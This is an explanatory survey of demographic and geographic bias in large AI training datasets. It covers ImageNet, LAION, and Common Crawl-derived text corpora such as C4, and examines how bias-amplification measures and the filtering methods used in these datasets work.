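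None of these changes affected copies that people already had. Crawford and Paglen noted in 2019 that researchers had downloaded such datasets countless times and used them in many products and papers. The web addresses of ImageNet's original pictures were also still available. Crawford and Paglen also point out that withdrawing a dataset prevents outsiders from inspecting it to find out where a model's faults came from. A restricted archive would let auditors inspect the data without offering the images to everyone again.

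### Pictures from a few rich countries

ImageNet's geographical skew is implicit because it appears only across the whole collection, not in any single picture. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, used web addresses and accompanying text to identify where pictures came from. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could locate came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They also located roughly 2 million of the approximately 9 million pictures in Open Images. Of these, 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. The pictures they could locate may not be typical of the rest, but China and India have more than a third of the world's people, so the shortage of pictures from those countries is probably real.

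To see how this affected models, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet often classified these men as "chain mail", a kind of armour. When the researchers checked which parts of the picture had most influenced the model, they found the face highlighted in every case they examined. The reason for the errors is therefore unclear, since the men's clothes seem the more obvious cause.

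*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six image-recognition systems on photographs of household objects from Dollar Street, a collection covering 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's income. Five were commercial systems from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a model trained on Tencent ML-Images. A result counted as correct if any of the system's top five predictions matched the object's label. All six were less accurate for poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six identified a bar of soap in a Nepali home as food.

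DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes in the training data. Popular image collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers mostly searched for pictures in English. Searching the photo site Flickr for "wedding" in Hindi brings up quite different pictures from the same search in English. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by retraining a model on more varied pictures.

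Dollar Street's labels may exaggerate the gap. They sometimes describe an object's purpose instead of the object, so in a poor home "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A program that answered "mat" would identify the object correctly but could be marked wrong. The project therefore added a second label to each picture, naming the object shown.

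The figures describe software from February 2019, so they are a poor guide to the gap in current models. Researchers still considered the gap an open problem several years later. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), people recorded how some 14,000 Dollar Street pictures differed from typical pictures of the same object, for example in pose, size or style. Such records can help distinguish unfamiliar objects from objects that are hard to see.

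### Bias amplification

A model can show a stronger skew than its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it using imSitu, a collection in which each picture has labels for an activity, such as cooking, and for who or what plays each part in it. They kept 212 activities that people do, with about 60,000 pictures. For each activity they calculated women's share of the people doing it:

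b(cooking, woman) = pictures of women cooking / (pictures of women cooking + pictures of men cooking).

They then trained a model to label both the activity and the person, ran it on new pictures and calculated the same share from its answers. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data but 84% in the model's answers, so the amplification was

0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18.

The average for a whole dataset is

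(1 / number of activities) × Σ (share in the model's answers − share in the training data),

where the sum covers each activity and whichever sex performed it in more than half of the training pictures. For imSitu the average was 0.050. It was higher, at 0.072, for activities in which one sex already had more than 70% of the pictures. Men were 87.8% of the people tuning something in the training data and 100% in the model's answers.

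Training that rewards only accuracy can turn a moderate majority into a much larger one. Suppose a model is given 100 pictures of cooking, 66 with a woman and 34 with a man, but can identify the person's sex in only half of them. It labels that half correctly, as 33 women and 17 men. For the other 50, its most accurate option is always to predict "woman", which is right about two times in three. It therefore reports 83 women, close to the figure in the experiment. If it predicted "man" for a third of the unclear pictures, it would preserve the original ratio but make more mistakes. Image generators raise the same concern.

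Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by adjusting the model's answers after training, so that each activity's ratio of men to women stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% in imSitu and by 47.5% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method does not remove the skew already in the training data. It also has to process a large batch of pictures together, because a single picture has no ratio to correct.

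### A corrected measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the original measure can give the wrong answer when a dataset has more men than women. Their example works as follows, with cooking as the activity:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pictures | 90 | 30 |
| People who are cooking | 30 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| People the model labels as cooking | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) |

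Women are twice as likely as men to be cooking, and the model exaggerates this difference as far as possible. But the original measure classifies cooking as a male activity because men are 30 of the 50 cooks. Men's share of the cooks falls from 60% to zero in the model's output, so the measure gives −0.6, which indicates a large reduction in bias.

This happened with COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. The original measure linked ovens with men because men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, even though their share of all the pictures was higher, at 71.2%. When the model strengthened the link between ovens and women, this counted as an improvement under the measure.

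The original measure also counts only the sex with the larger share of an activity, so it can give different scores to models that make the same number of errors. If 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are cooking, a model that misses the ten men who are cooking scores 0.2, while one that wrongly labels the ten women who are not cooking as cooking scores only 0.033.

The corrected measure starts from how likely members of each group are to do the activity:

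Δ = P(model predicts cooking, given a woman) − P(cooking, given a woman).

If women and cooking appear together in the data more often than chance would produce, an increase counts as amplification. If they appear together less often than chance, a decrease does. The overall score is the average over all groups and activities:

amplification = (1 / (number of groups × number of activities)) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)],

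where y is 1 for a pair that appears together more often than chance and 0 otherwise. In the table, Δ is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 for women and 0 − 0.33 = −0.33 for men. Men and cooking appear together less often than chance, so the men's figure changes sign, and the average is 0.33. The measure now correctly reports strong amplification.

Wang and Russakovsky also calculate a second score with the two conditions reversed, which shows whether the model predicts a person's sex from the activity or object. The two errors need different remedies. In COCO, men's share of pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's answers. The model labelled too many people near keyboards as men, even though it reported keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men. Engineers could avoid the mislabelling by having the model use the label "person" unless there is good reason to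 predict sex.

Another experiment supports this explanation. When Wang and Russakovsky completely covered the people in the pictures, the tendency to guess sex from objects rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The original measure also rose, but it could not identify which kind of error caused the increase.

Much of the amplification in COCO may have come from a tendency to answer "man". The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that the totals matched, the original measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction had reduced it only to 0.021. The recalculation covers only COCO, so it does not explain the cooking result in imSitu.

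The later method *DPA* (2024) keeps the corrected definition's distinction between the two directions. Measurements still vary by chance, because separate training runs can produce models with the same accuracy but quite different amplification. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend reporting a margin of error, which 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed left out.

Any such measure also depends on the data used as the correct baseline. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its answers had an amplification of 0.137 when compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when compared with US labour statistics. A perfectly accurate model would have zero amplification even if its training data were badly skewed. The COMPAS risk scores had almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, despite the gap in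 false positive rates between Black and white defendants.

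## LAION: image and caption pairs taken from the web

ImageNet's creators paid tens of thousands of people to check that each picture matched its label. Newer and much larger collections use software for this check and take their labels from the web. The best studied come from LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets for AI research. LAION-400M, released in 2021, contains about 414 million image-caption pairs. LAION-5B, released in 2022, contains more than 5 billion. Most audits of LAION-5B use its English part, LAION-2B-en, which has 2.32 billion pairs.

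### From web pages to training pairs

The captions come from alternative text (alt text), a short description that a website can attach to a picture, mainly for blind people who use screen-reading software. The LAION team extracted pictures and alt text from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. Much alt text is poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text and 10.9% of the rest had useless text such as "blank". Other websites fill it with terms meant to raise their search rankings.

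To discard captions that had little to do with their pictures, the LAION team used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image and text pairs that it did not release. CLIP converts a picture or a piece of text into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how well they match. During training, CLIP receives a batch of pairs, and its vectors change until each picture lies closer to its own caption than to the others. The quantity to increase is

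exp(cos(picture, own caption) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(picture, caption) / τ),

where the sum covers every caption in the batch and τ controls how much small differences in the cosine count. The same calculation also runs in reverse, from each caption to the pictures.

The team kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and lowered the threshold to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. LAION-5B started from about 50 billion pairs, and the filter removed roughly nine in ten of them.

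Researchers then trained open versions of CLIP on the LAION datasets. These models can search for pictures or sort them into any categories a user describes in words. Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from a written prompt, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. It also uses the text half of OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts. Biases in CLIP can therefore reach Stable Diffusion through both the choice of training pictures and the processing of prompts.

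### Hateful and sexualised content

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed ordinary words into the search page LAION published with the dataset. Words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "aunty" returned pictures from pornographic websites, and some of the pictures they found showed rape.

The search page used CLIP to choose its results, so the fault might have been in CLIP rather than the dataset. Birhane and colleagues therefore searched the captions directly. The word "Latina" appeared in 37,769 of them, and 28.2% of these had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and about 16% for "nun".

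These percentages are rough because the list included everyday words such as "hot" and "adult", and a search that matched parts of words would also have flagged "photo". LAION's automatic safety tag rated most of the flagged "Desi" pictures as unlikely to be unsafe, which the researchers took as evidence that the tag was unreliable. The tag still rated at least 918 of the "Latina" pictures (2.4%) as unsafe, whereas LAION had put the rate for the whole dataset below 1%.

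Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared a sample of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A program scored each caption for hatefulness, for aggression and for whether it targeted a person or group. The share of captions scoring above 0.5 on at least one of these was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

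Birhane and colleagues report this as a rise of nearly 12%, a cautious figure because it compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger dataset with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one. The best estimates differ by 15%. The rate rose from about 3.0 captions in 1,000 to about 3.4. The number of such captions grew much more, from roughly 1.2 million to 8 million, mainly because the dataset grew. They suggest that the lower CLIP threshold let in worse pairs, or that the LAION team drew on worse parts of the web archive, but they did not test either explanation.

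"Hateful" only loosely describes what the program detects. It gave a score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that government spending would go to illegal immigrants. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran the same program on the full dataset and found that many of the high scores were for sexually explicit material. Captions of pictures of women also scored higher than captions of pictures of men, though the program's training data focused on hostility to women and immigrants.

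LAION later gave each picture a safety score based on the picture alone. When Birhane and colleagues removed the pairs above the recommended limit, 0.24% of the remaining captions still counted as hateful. Some described sexual violence against women, although the pictures they accompanied were harmless. A filter would have to check both the picture and the text to catch such pairs.

In December 2023 LAION took LAION-5B offline, after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

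### Groups that the filter removes

The slurs and pornography are explicit bias. The CLIP filter also introduces an implicit bias by discarding pairs about some groups more often than others. Hong and colleagues measured this on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a web collection built much like LAION's. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, a standard choice for this collection.

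Captions that contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed CLIP filtering less often than captions that named other groups, although nobody had designed CLIP to detect offensive language. English captions passed 48% of the time. They made up 35.5% of a sample before filtering, so their share afterwards would be about 57%. The increase is unsurprising because OpenAI had trained CLIP on English text, but it makes the filtered data less useful for other languages.

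The filter also increased the degree to which men outnumbered women in the pictures. Amazon's face-analysis software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled pictures. The share of these faces it classed as male rose from 58.7% before filtering to 62.1% afterwards. A second method, which compared the pictures with portraits of people who had stated their own gender, gave a smaller rise, from 55.7% to 58.2%. The effect varied with age. Pictures of older women passed the filter less often than those of older men, but pictures of girls passed more often than those of boys.

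Pictures that the second method classed as showing Black people passed the filter at the highest rate, and those it classed as showing Asian people passed at the lowest. White people were about two-thirds of the faces before filtering, so the filter did not simply favour the largest group.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be responding to differences in the captions, since some websites have better alt text than others. Their group labels also come from software that makes errors. The filtered data is skewed whatever the cause, but a different filter would not necessarily remove the skew. The datasets' creators chose their filtering thresholds partly for the resulting models' accuracy on ImageNet, which does not show which people the filter removed.

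### Dataset size and racist labels

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested whether CLIP models trained on the larger LAION dataset were more likely to give people racist labels. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. The people in the portraits had chosen their own race and gender from a short list.

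Each model compared every face with eight phrases, such as "A photo of a criminal". The other seven phrases used the labels "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief" and "suspicious person". The models calculated the scores with the formula used in CLIP's training, with the eight phrases in place of the captions and τ set to 0.01. At that setting, if the cosine is 0.25 for "criminal" and 0.24 for "human being", the score for "criminal" is 2.7 times the score for "human being", so a tiny difference in cosine can decide the label.

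The study covers 14 models, but only three designs had a version trained on each dataset. The table shows how often each of these three labelled men's faces "criminal" after training on LAION-400M and after training on LAION-2B-en.

| Model design | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
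| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

In the two smaller designs, more data made the label "criminal" much rarer for men of every race, but in the larger design the label became much more common. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced that the probability of labelling Black and Latino people as criminals rises with the size of the dataset, but this happened only in the larger design.

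Even there, most of the rise for Black and Latino men came from "criminal" replacing "suspicious person", another insulting label. In the paper's breakdown, "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points for Black men, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. For Latino men, "criminal" rose by 69 points and "suspicious person" fell by 75. The two labels together grew most for white women, by 55 points. The table is therefore weak evidence that a larger dataset makes models more racist. It is better evidence of a persistent gap between groups, since all six models labelled Black and Latino men "criminal" more often than Asian men, and five labelled both groups that way more often than white men.

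The choice of labels also inflates the rates, because only one of the eight was acceptable. When OpenAI tested its CLIP model by adding the seven offensive labels to a list of ordinary ones, about 14% of the pictures of Black people received an offensive label. Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels, phrasings or models could reverse their results. They add that training batch size and the number of passes through the data probably mattered too, so the dataset was not the only difference between the paired models.

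According to Girrbach and colleagues, Al Sahili and colleagues found in 2025 that training open CLIP models on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their racial skew. They concluded that what a dataset contains matters more than its size.

### Two hundred million labelled people

Until recently nobody had counted the people in a dataset of this size. Girrbach and colleagues did so for the 375.7 million pairs in LAION-400M that were still online in September 2022, about 91% of the original. A detection program drew a box around every person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size the gender labels from software and from people no longer matched reliably. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

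Three AI models then labelled a sample of the boxes by perceived gender, and another sample by perceived race or ethnicity. The researchers trained two classifiers, mostly on boxes where all three models agreed, and used them to label the rest. About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The remainder were unclear or contained people of both sexes. White people were the largest racial group, at about 28% of the boxes, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not assign a race for more than half the boxes.

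To look for stereotypes, Girrbach and colleagues collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "arrest" and "corruption". They compared each group's share of these pictures with its usual share:

Δ = share among pictures with crime words / usual share − 1.

| Perceived group | Δ |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
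| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If a group were normally 2% of the people in the pictures, a change of +206% would raise its share to about 6%. The figures do not mean that the captions call these people criminals, because the list includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "suspect", so a picture could show a lawyer, a police officer or someone a court had cleared. The list also includes "battery", which usually has nothing to do with crime. Much of the pattern could come from accurate news captions and so reflect which events photographers cover. CLIP's training does not distinguish between these cases, because it brings a picture closer to all the words in its caption.

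The sentiment of the captions followed a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues found that, among non-neutral captions, 33% were negative for pictures of men and 21% for pictures of women. The share was highest for people perceived as Middle Eastern, at 40%. Captions for women were therefore more positive on average, but they also scored higher for hate speech. Both can be true because an average can hide a small number of extreme captions.

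The researchers also looked for topics associated with each combination of gender and race. They had a model write a new description of every person, then grouped the descriptions by theme using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's vector down into a few recurring features. They used pointwise mutual information to find the topics most strongly associated with each group. For Middle Eastern men, these included Islam, weapons and the military, and for Black men, basketball, football and assault or injury. For white women, they included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers. A few results look like noise, such as "volcanic eruption" for Black women, which the researchers could not explain. The topics come from one model's descriptions of the pictures, not from what websites wrote about them.

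### Reliability of the labels

Two people checked the classifier's gender and race labels on 648 pictures. They never chose male where the classifier had chosen female, or the reverse, though they sometimes called a picture unclear or mixed when the classifier had chosen one sex. On race, the classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.638 between a person and the classifier and a kappa of 0.654 between the two people. The classifier also tended to confuse the same groups as they did, for example white, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

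A kappa of 0.654 is too low to treat the racial labels as facts about the people pictured, who did not report their own race. The labels record how a person looks to an observer, which is still useful for studying stereotypes. Random labeling errors usually blur differences between groups, so they are unlikely to have produced a figure as large as +206%.

Classification mistakes that depend on a picture's setting could have inflated the link between Middle Eastern people and violence. The gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was barely visible. If the race classifier similarly used a military uniform or a desert as a sign that someone was Middle Eastern, its mistakes would strengthen the link. The researchers had found its training pictures by searching captions for words related to each group's countries, so the classifier may have learned such cues from news photographs.

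The boxes labelled "unclear" also cast doubt on the race results. Those results describe fewer than half of the people in the boxes, and these people may differ from the rest. The classifier chose "unclear" more often than the human checkers did. Its scores for "Black" and "unclear" also tended to rise together, which could mean that it missed more Black people than white people.

### The link from data to models

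*Gender Shades* could not connect errors in commercial software to training data, because the companies kept their data secret. Because LAION is open, Girrbach and colleagues could measure the connection for gender. They took more than 2,000 words for occupations and social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they selected the pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

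They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate each word c with women, using a relative of WEAT that replaces the attribute words with pictures:

d(c) = (mean cosine of c with pictures of women − mean cosine of c with pictures of men) / standard deviation of all these cosines.

If the mean cosine for "nurse" were 0.26 with the women and 0.24 with the men, and the standard deviation were 0.02, the score would be 1.

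The female share in the data predicted the association in the model well. In one CLIP model, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which collection supplied the pictures of women and men. R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that a straight-line fit explains, was between 0.57 and 0.71 and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. Other CLIP models trained on the dataset gave similar results.

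For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used a longer list of 3,710 words, including rarer ones. They generated 100 pictures for each word with each of two versions of the program, 742,000 in all, and calculated the share that showed women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. These versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the comparison assumes that words and genders are associated in much the same way in both datasets.

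An R² of 0.64 describes how closely the generator's ranking and relative spacing of the words follow the data's. It ignores their overall level, and it does not mean that the data caused 64% of the bias. Suppose women are 30%, 50% and 70% of the people pictured with three words in the data, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the generator's images. R² would be 1, although the generator's share of women is 20 percentage points too low for every word. R² would also be 1 if the shares were 40%, 50% and 60% in the data and 20%, 50% and 80% in the generated images, which would triple every departure from equality.

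The correlation also does not prove that LAION caused the models' associations. Stereotypes about nurses and engineers recur across the web, so a model trained on other web data might fit LAION's figures nearly as well. LAION also includes only pairs that passed a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP, whose own biases could have shaped the dataset. A direct test would be to change the share of women pictured with certain words, retrain the model and see whether its associations changed. Brunet and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newspaper articles and word embeddings, but repeating it with CLIP would require far more computing power.

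The unexplained 30–40% has several possible sources. A word can pick up an association indirectly, from other words that often appear beside it in captions. The relationship is also not quite linear. In Stable Diffusion, many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produce mostly pictures of men. But fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The fit was much weaker within narrower sets of words, such as crime words or personality traits, where the correlation between data and model was positive but low.

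The researchers also tried to measure the link for race, but the result was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The crime figures for Black and Middle Eastern people therefore describe only the dataset. They make it plausible that CLIP learned its racial stereotypes from such data, but nobody has yet measured that link as they have for gender.

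### Apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion

Image generators seem to exaggerate the stereotypes in their training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of this effect comes from comparing the wrong pictures. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion, using four short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and generating 500 pictures for each prompt and occupation. They compared these with LAION pictures whose captions named the occupation. Their measure of amplification is

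A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. In their example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training data and 10% of those generated, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

But about 60% of the training captions mention gender, while the prompts do not. Caption writers are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions specified the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. In images whose captions leave gender out, as the prompts do, women are only 10% of the engineers. Women are also 10% of the engineers in the generated images, so A is zero.

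Other differences in wording matter too. For example, "president" in a caption often means the head of a company or club, while the short prompt mostly produces images of national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions most similar to the prompts. In a final test, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
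|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, and the generator nearly always follows it. For captions that don't state gender, the average was 2.05.

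This is strong evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the patterns it learned. But users type short prompts rather than training captions, so someone who asks for an engineer will still get a smaller share of women than there is among the engineers in the training pictures. The correction changes the explanation for that gap and therefore the remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

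An earlier study, *Fair Diffusion* (2023), found no consistent amplification even without this correction. The gender skew for coaches was about the same in Stable Diffusion's pictures as in LAION-5B, while the skew for designers was smaller in the generated pictures.

An average amplification of 4.35 points remained after the matching. It was statistically significant with two of the four prompts but could be due to chance with the other two. The averages also leave out occupations that leaned towards one sex in the data and the other in the output. Small changes in prompt wording had large effects, with "A portrait photo of an attorney" producing mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. Part of the remaining amplification may come from CLIP's text encoder, which processes every prompt, but researchers cannot check this because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training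 data.

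## Web text used to train language models

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pre-training, a long first stage in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied LAION's pictures and captions. Web pages contain their writers' stereotypes, as books and news articles do. Developers discard most of the archive before training, which adds further skew because their filters remove some people's writing more often than others'.

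Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran common filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They applied the first three filters in this table separately and the last two as complete recipes.

| Filter | Text left |
|---|---|
| English-language detection | 28.2% |
| Removal of pages with much repeated text | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
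| RefinedWeb (these filters and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Much of the loss is harmless or intended, since the archive is full of menus, spam and text in other languages. But when filtering keeps only one token in fifty, small biases in the filters can change whose English the model is trained on.

### The sources of C4

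Researchers at Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and used it to train a model called T5. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first detailed accounts of its contents. The Google researchers started from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and removed lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word on a blocklist. Of 1.1 billion pages identified as English, 365 million remained, containing 156 billion tokens.

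Google's patent search site contributed the most text. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many were probably machine translations. News sites, Wikipedia and scientific publishers were also among the largest sources.

Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages from C4. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the next-largest English-speaking populations, but India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and the other three each hosted at most 0.1% as many. These figures probably overstate the gap, because a business in Lagos may rent space on an American server. Even so, the differences are so large that C4 is unlikely to represent the world's English-speaking populations in proportion to their size.

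### Language detection

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages the filters remove, using the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl, extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location where possible, and paired each "about" page with another page from the same site. They then ran ten filters, including four language detectors, on these other pages and compared whose pages scored lowest.

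All the pages were at least partly in English, but the language detectors tended to give low scores to pages from Asia. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains some of this, since 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group about equipment and product quality, and product listings get low scores wherever they come from. But Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on every detector after the researchers adjusted for topic and page length.

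Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the detectors had rejected and found two reasons for the rejections. Some paragraphs were in English but full of product names, personal names or places outside the English-speaking world. Others were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, on pages that repeated their content in two languages or mixed the two. A detector that scores such a page as a whole can discard its English text too. The study probably understates the loss, because it included only pages that one of the four detectors had rated more likely than not to be English. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, so the pattern is not simply a divide between rich and poor countries.

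### Blocklists and toxicity filters

C4's blocklist began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene words. It contains slurs and words such as "sex" and "porn", and a single match removes the whole page. It removed 7.6% of C4's pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of its tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

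Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientation were more likely than other identity words to appear on removed pages. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" ones. Some of these inoffensive pages discussed same-sex marriage.

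They also used a program that estimates which variety of English a text resembles. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. This skew is implicit, even though anyone can read the list of blocked words. It arises partly because some of those words are less offensive, or inoffensive, among the people who use them. For example, the blocklist treats a slur the same way whether it appears in a conversation between Black friends who have reclaimed it or in a racist post.

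More recent toxicity filters score the whole text with a classifier instead of looking for single words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared two word lists, including the sexual-vocabulary list used for C4, with two classifiers. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs once it is in use. The researchers took sentences from 102,727 English pages in Common Crawl and identified mentions of gender and national origin. In total, 72,659 sentences were flagged by at least one of the four filters. The table gives the share of these that C4's list and each guardrail flagged.

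| Sentences mentioning | C4's word list | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

By contrast, the other word list, which contains racist and misogynist slurs, flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%).

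Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the systems disproportionately erase marginalised groups, but the percentages cannot establish this for the filters, because they cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose a collection has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the four filters together flag 100 about group A and 1,000 about group B. If the word list flagged 77 of those about A and 480 of those about B, a table like this would give its rates as 77% and 48%, even though it flagged 0.77% of all the sentences about A and 4.8% of all those about B. The Central American figures may come largely from pornographic advertising, which also dominated many of LAION's captions containing "Latina".

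Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One of these described a film whose characters include an African American drag queen. All four filters also passed some text that the students found objectionable, such as an advertisement that they read as sexualising women of a particular race. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the 88.5% does not estimate the filters' usual error rate. The students agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46.

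### Quality filters

After removing foreign and offensive text, many developers try to keep only well-written pages. For GPT-3, the company OpenAI trained a classifier to tell pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of Common Crawl. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. It is a logistic regression, which calculates

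P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))),

where each x records how often a word or short phrase appears in the page, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. Phrases typical of the reference texts have positive weights. If everything inside the inner brackets adds up to 1, the page scores 0.73, and if it adds up to −1, the page scores 0.27. Low-scoring pages had a smaller chance of entering GPT-3's training data.

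The researchers ran their copy of the quality filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, matched to census data by ZIP code. Larger schools and those in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas had higher average scores. Each effect was modest. A one-point rise on the 100-point scale corresponded to an increase of 14 percentage points in the share of urban residents, 17 points in the share of adults with degrees, a doubling of home prices, or roughly four times as many pupils.

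The effects add up, however. Take a school in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in a fully rural one where 20% do. If the urban school has four times as many pupils and the homes near it cost four times as much, the fitted model predicts a gap of about

6.9 + 2.4 + 2.0 + 1.2 = 12.5 points.

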